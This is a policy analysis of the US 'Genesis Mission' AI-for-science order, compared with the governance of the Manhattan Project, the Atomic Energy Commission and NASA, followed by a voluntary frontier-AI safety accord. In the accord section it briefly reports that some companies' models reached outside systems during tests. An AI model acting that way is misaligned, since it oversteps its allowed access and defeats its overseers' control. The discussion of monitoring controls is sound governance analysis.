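In the order's opening section, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead names the Apollo program as the inspiration. Gil mentioned both in *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*. These comparisons are about ambition, but the earlier projects also show other ways a government can control a large technology program.

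Congress gave the Manhattan Project's work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created NASA, which ran Apollo, through the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958.

| Question | Manhattan Project | Atomic Energy Commission | NASA | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An Army general, under a small policy committee | Five civilian commissioners | One civilian administrator | The Secretary of Energy, with the President's science adviser |
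| What law stands behind it? | Temporary war powers | The 1946 act | The 1958 act | An executive order that relies on existing laws |
| How does the government bind private partners? | Contracts; it owns the main plants and most patents | Contracts, under a near-monopoly on nuclear material | Contracts; it owns inventions unless it waives its rights | Memoranda, research agreements and awards; ownership varies |
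| Who outside the executive must be told? | Nobody; officials briefed a few members of Congress | A joint committee of Congress, and Congress as a whole | Congress, and the public where possible | Nobody, under the order |
| Who can stop it? | In practice, the President | The President or Congress | The President or Congress | The President or Congress |

### Who decided

In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt restricted decisions on atomic policy to a handful of people, including the Vice President, the Secretary of War and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and answered to a Military Policy Committee of Bush, a general and an admiral. The structure was simple, and Groves could make large decisions quickly.

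The 1946 act put civilians in charge. The President chose the five commissioners and the Senate had to confirm them. The act listed inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing them, which gave them more independence than cabinet secretaries have. The Senate took more than two months to confirm David Lilienthal, President Truman's choice for chairman.

NASA's single administrator is closer to the Genesis model. But the 1958 act created a council, chaired by the President, that helped him resolve differences between NASA and other agencies. The Genesis order has no equivalent procedure for resolving disagreements between Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. The Senate confirmed Wright, Kratsios and Gil to their main government posts before Trump signed the order, so senators could not ask them how they would run the Mission.

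### The law and the money

The Manhattan Project relied on emergency powers. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let the President exempt war contracts from the usual contracting laws. The project cost about $2 billion, largely from War Department appropriations. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* recounts that congressional leaders helped hide the money in spending bills. Most members therefore voted for the project without knowing it existed.

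Wright has no such powers and no hidden budget. He depends on ordinary contracting law and on money Congress provides for the Energy Department's regular programs.

Urgency alone does not explain why the Mission has no statute of its own. Congress passed the NASA act less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the Mission has now run for longer than that. The GENESIS Act would give the Mission a statute.

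CAFE, a legal-affairs publisher, also listed the Human Genome Project, Apollo and the BRAIN Initiative as large science programs that went through Congress. The BRAIN Initiative is a weaker example than CAFE suggested, because President Obama announced it in April 2013 relying on existing agencies and a budget request. The law that CAFE cited, the 21st Century Cures Act, followed in December 2016. That makes the BRAIN Initiative a closer legal precedent for the Mission than the Manhattan Project is, although it did not include work on nuclear weapons. It also suggests that a president can start a science program and win a firmer basis for it later.

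### Private partners

Companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant and received the patents.

Congress went further in 1946, when it made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material, which can fuel a bomb or a reactor, and of nearly all the facilities that could produce it. It also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing that material or making atomic weapons. The 1958 act was less strict. It gave the government ownership of inventions made under NASA contracts but let NASA's administrator waive those rights.

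The Mission uses legal tools from the 1940s and 1950s. Contractors operate its laboratories, an arrangement that dates from the Manhattan Project. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 let NASA enter into "other transactions", the kind of agreement the Energy Department used for the Mission's 2026 research awards.

The partners' bargaining position has changed more than the contracts have. DuPont had no atomic business to protect in 1942. OpenAI and Nvidia already own the models and chip designs the laboratories want to use, and they have many other customers, so Wright could not easily demand the terms Groves got.

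### Who outside the executive was told

For most of World War II, almost nobody in Congress knew about the atomic bomb. According to Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, senior War Department officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 because they needed more money. They briefed a small group of senators that June.

The 1946 act replaced these favors with a legal duty. It created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" and to report to Congress every January and July. NASA had to send Congress two reports a year through the President, and to give the public the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work.

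The Mission's annual report goes only to the President, which on paper puts the order closer to the Manhattan Project than to the later statutes. In practice, the Mission is far more open than the Manhattan Project was. The department has published its challenges, research awards and sample contracts, and Gil has answered questions at a public hearing.

A duty to inform Congress also does not guarantee skeptical oversight, because members who know a program well can become its strongest supporters. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed Truman to build it, and Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950.

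### Who could stop it

In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation of war spending, asked about the work at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and Truman did. Congress could in theory have cut off the money, but almost none of its members knew what it was for.

Under the 1946 act, the commission could make atomic bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year, so production could not continue by default.

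Before licensing a new civilian use of atomic energy, the act also required the commission to write a report estimating the use's "social, political, economic, and international effects". The President would send the report to Congress, and the commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days.

A similar rule for the Mission would require the department to explain the likely effects of a new model, such as one for designing proteins, before releasing it. A 90-day wait would be far too long for routine software updates, but it might be reasonable for the first model with a dangerous new ability. The Genesis order requires no effects report or waiting period.

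Congress strengthened its control over NASA in 1959 by requiring a yearly authorization law as well as an appropriation. NASA canceled its last three planned Moon landings in 1970 under pressure from shrinking budgets. Congress can also cut the Genesis Mission's budget, though the money is spread across several accounts.

### The case that it shows fast coordination

The administration presents the Mission as evidence that the government can act quickly with its existing powers. The White House called it "a historic mobilization of resources". In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, Gil said the partnership with technology companies would "mobilize the entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise". He told Axios that the government should be "much more proactive" about AI, and he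 wants it to help shape new technologies before a crisis arrives or China gains an advantage.

The first year gives this view some support. Within eight months of the order, the department had published its challenges, shown a version of the Platform and selected 278 research teams, all without a new law. The speed is less impressive because much of this built on older plans and projects, but reusing existing work was part of the order's purpose.

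Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supported the Mission's ambition but thought its main test was institutional. They called it an attempt to organize American research around a national goal "without emergency powers". Vannevar Bush had wartime urgency and could build new institutions, whereas Wright and Kratsios have to persuade existing ones. They wrote that if the Mission worked, it would prove that "U.S. institutions can evolve as fast as U.S. technology".

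They expected data to be one of the main obstacles. Universities often keep the results of experiments done at the department's facilities on their own systems, and many large projects have foreign partners. Combining such data takes legal agreements and trust, which an executive order cannot impose.

Girishankar and Borges suggested judging the Mission partly by whether agencies share data better and whether more universities and small firms take part. The Mission has done well on university participation, since universities lead most of the first research projects. There is no comparable public measure of data sharing. The case for fast coordination is therefore stronger for handing out awards than for the harder task of changing how agencies work together.

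Jamison (2025), in *Trump's Genesis Mission Needs the One Thing Washington Hates*, also supported the order. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he called it "a bold and correct step" but warned that bureaucracy could bury it. He proposed making compliance "non-negotiable" for federal agencies, which would bring the Mission closer to Groves's system of command. This could get an unwilling agency to share its data, within the limits of privacy and other laws. But it would make officials accountable to the President without giving outsiders any more information.

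### The case that it is only a science program

A second view is that the order shows little about how the United States would govern a project to build the most capable general AI. Sokhansanj and Arnold came closest to this view, describing the order as "establishing the groundwork for a future AI-enabled and automated science infrastructure" and noting that most of its early tasks were coordination and planning. They also saw it as a chance for the government to learn how to oversee AI in science.

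IFP put industry's investment in new data centers for AI at more than $100 billion, over 160 times the roughly $614 million in the Mission's early awards and main competition. The comparison leaves out the Mission's supercomputers, and the two sums may not cover the same period, but no plausible correction would close the gap. IFP advised the department to consider whether it could do more by coordinating the work and reducing its risks than by trying to lead alone. It also wanted the department to be clear about what a new AI model would add before paying for one.

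The Mission also differs from the project that critics of a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually have in mind. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warned that secret, centralized development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would concentrate power and damage public trust. It drew a comparison with nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. The order does not mention AGI. The Mission's work is spread across 17 laboratories and hundreds of other institutions, and although some of it is secret, most is not.

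One good reply is that work on science could still feed into general AI. The Federal Register text requires computing "capable of supporting large-scale model training", and Sokhansanj and Arnold expected a successful Mission to produce data that would help train more capable models. Many of the companies that could use such data are already partners.

The second reply is that the order can be a precedent for how a president sets up a project, even if it is a weak guide to frontier AI today. A future president could use the same pieces (an executive order, existing budgets, voluntary agreements with companies and a yearly report to the White House) for a much more powerful system. That project would face more legal and financial obstacles, particularly if it needed tens of billions of dollars from Congress, but its lawyers could cite the Mission as an example of a president starting a national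 AI program this way.

### The case that it has too few outside checks

CAFE made the broadest criticism soon after Trump signed the order. It described the government as "building a centralized AI platform, choosing which companies become partners", with the commercial terms to follow. It called this "industrial policy with national security branding" and wanted the administration to "make the case to Congress".

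In *Trump's AI "Manhattan Project"?* (Maize, 2025), a free-market critic objected to "centralized government actions" that sidestep normal economic policy. VentureBeat's *What enterprises should know about the White House's new AI Manhattan Project* quotes a developer at the small AI company Nous Research, who posts as Teknium, asking, "So is this just a subsidy for big labs or what".

The criticism that the mission subsidizes companies does not describe well where the cash goes, because partners have pledged far more in AI tools and computing than companies stand to receive from the research awards. Partners can still gain through unpublished data, influence over technical standards or future sales to the laboratories.

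The claim that the government is picking winners is also only partly right. The government made the main research awards through an open competition. It signed the memoranda without one, and their terms remain unpublished, but the signatories include direct competitors.

In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion article in the *South China Morning Post*, Zhang Zhipeng argued that the government had too little power over the companies. He wrote that it set the agenda and controlled the patents in the 1940s, but had since gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

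In one example, he misread section 3 as requiring the Secretary to "secure access" to proprietary datasets, as a customer might. In the order, "secure" is an adjective. The Platform must provide "secure access to appropriate datasets", so the clause is about protecting the data. He also exaggerated in calling the government a mere tenant, since it still owns the laboratories and much of their equipment. But IFP agreed that private companies lead in applying AI to research and often have more computing power, talent and money. The department's dependence on these companies limits what it can demand from them.

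CAFE feared that the government would favor companies, while Zhang Zhipeng feared that it would depend on them. Both could happen at once, because officials who need a company's model may accept poor terms, and nobody outside can object if the agreement stays private. A stronger government negotiator would not fix the lack of disclosure, and the department would still have no model of its own if it published the agreement.

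Defenders of the Mission can answer that the order is not its only source of control. Congress decides its funding, auditors can examine it, and ordinary laws on privacy, security and conflicts of interest still apply. This is a strong answer to the charge that the Mission has escaped the law, but a weaker one on outside checks, because most of those bodies have to decide to investigate. The 1946 act, by contrast, required the commission to bring information to Congress whether or not anyone had asked.

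### A separate accord for frontier models

The administration has addressed the safety of the leading companies' general models through instruments other than the order. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control that companies should put in place:

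1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
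4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from the teams and auditors.

The reference to hacking followed several incidents in which companies' models had reached outside systems during tests.

The Accord is voluntary. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "a statement of principles", and Trump said the companies would "be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump also called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

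People disagreed about whether this was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the former AI czar, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", and Duball quoted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg using the same words. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies.

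The Accord leaves room for later laws. A voluntary agreement was probably the quickest way to get six rivals to accept the same basic controls while Congress could not agree on legislation.

In early December the companies agreed on dates, which the Accord had lacked. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each would form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The December list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI, which was on the September list. Elon Musk leads both.

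Under the Accord, the answers to the table's five questions mostly involve the companies themselves. They decide how to design the controls, which no statute requires, and the reports go to their own boards. The Accord gives officials no new legal power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

A third instrument, an order Trump signed in June 2026, seeks government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Three months later, the framework for that access was still not public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release it.

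This division of work supports the view that the Mission is mainly a science program. If the administration had meant the Genesis order to govern the most capable models, it would have had less need for the June order or the Accord. Kratsios connects the two efforts, since he helps lead the Mission and attended the December meeting on the Accord. But the Accord is a set of promises by companies about their own models, and the Energy Department did not sign it.

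That could matter for models a laboratory builds with a partner. Suppose a laboratory and Google jointly train a model to design proteins. Google's auditor might examine it if Google counts it as a frontier model. If Google considers it too specialized, or the laboratory trains it alone, the Accord would probably not apply. The decision to release the model would then rest with Wright or depend on what the laboratory and its partner had agreed, except under the research awards, whose sample terms require some safety reviews.
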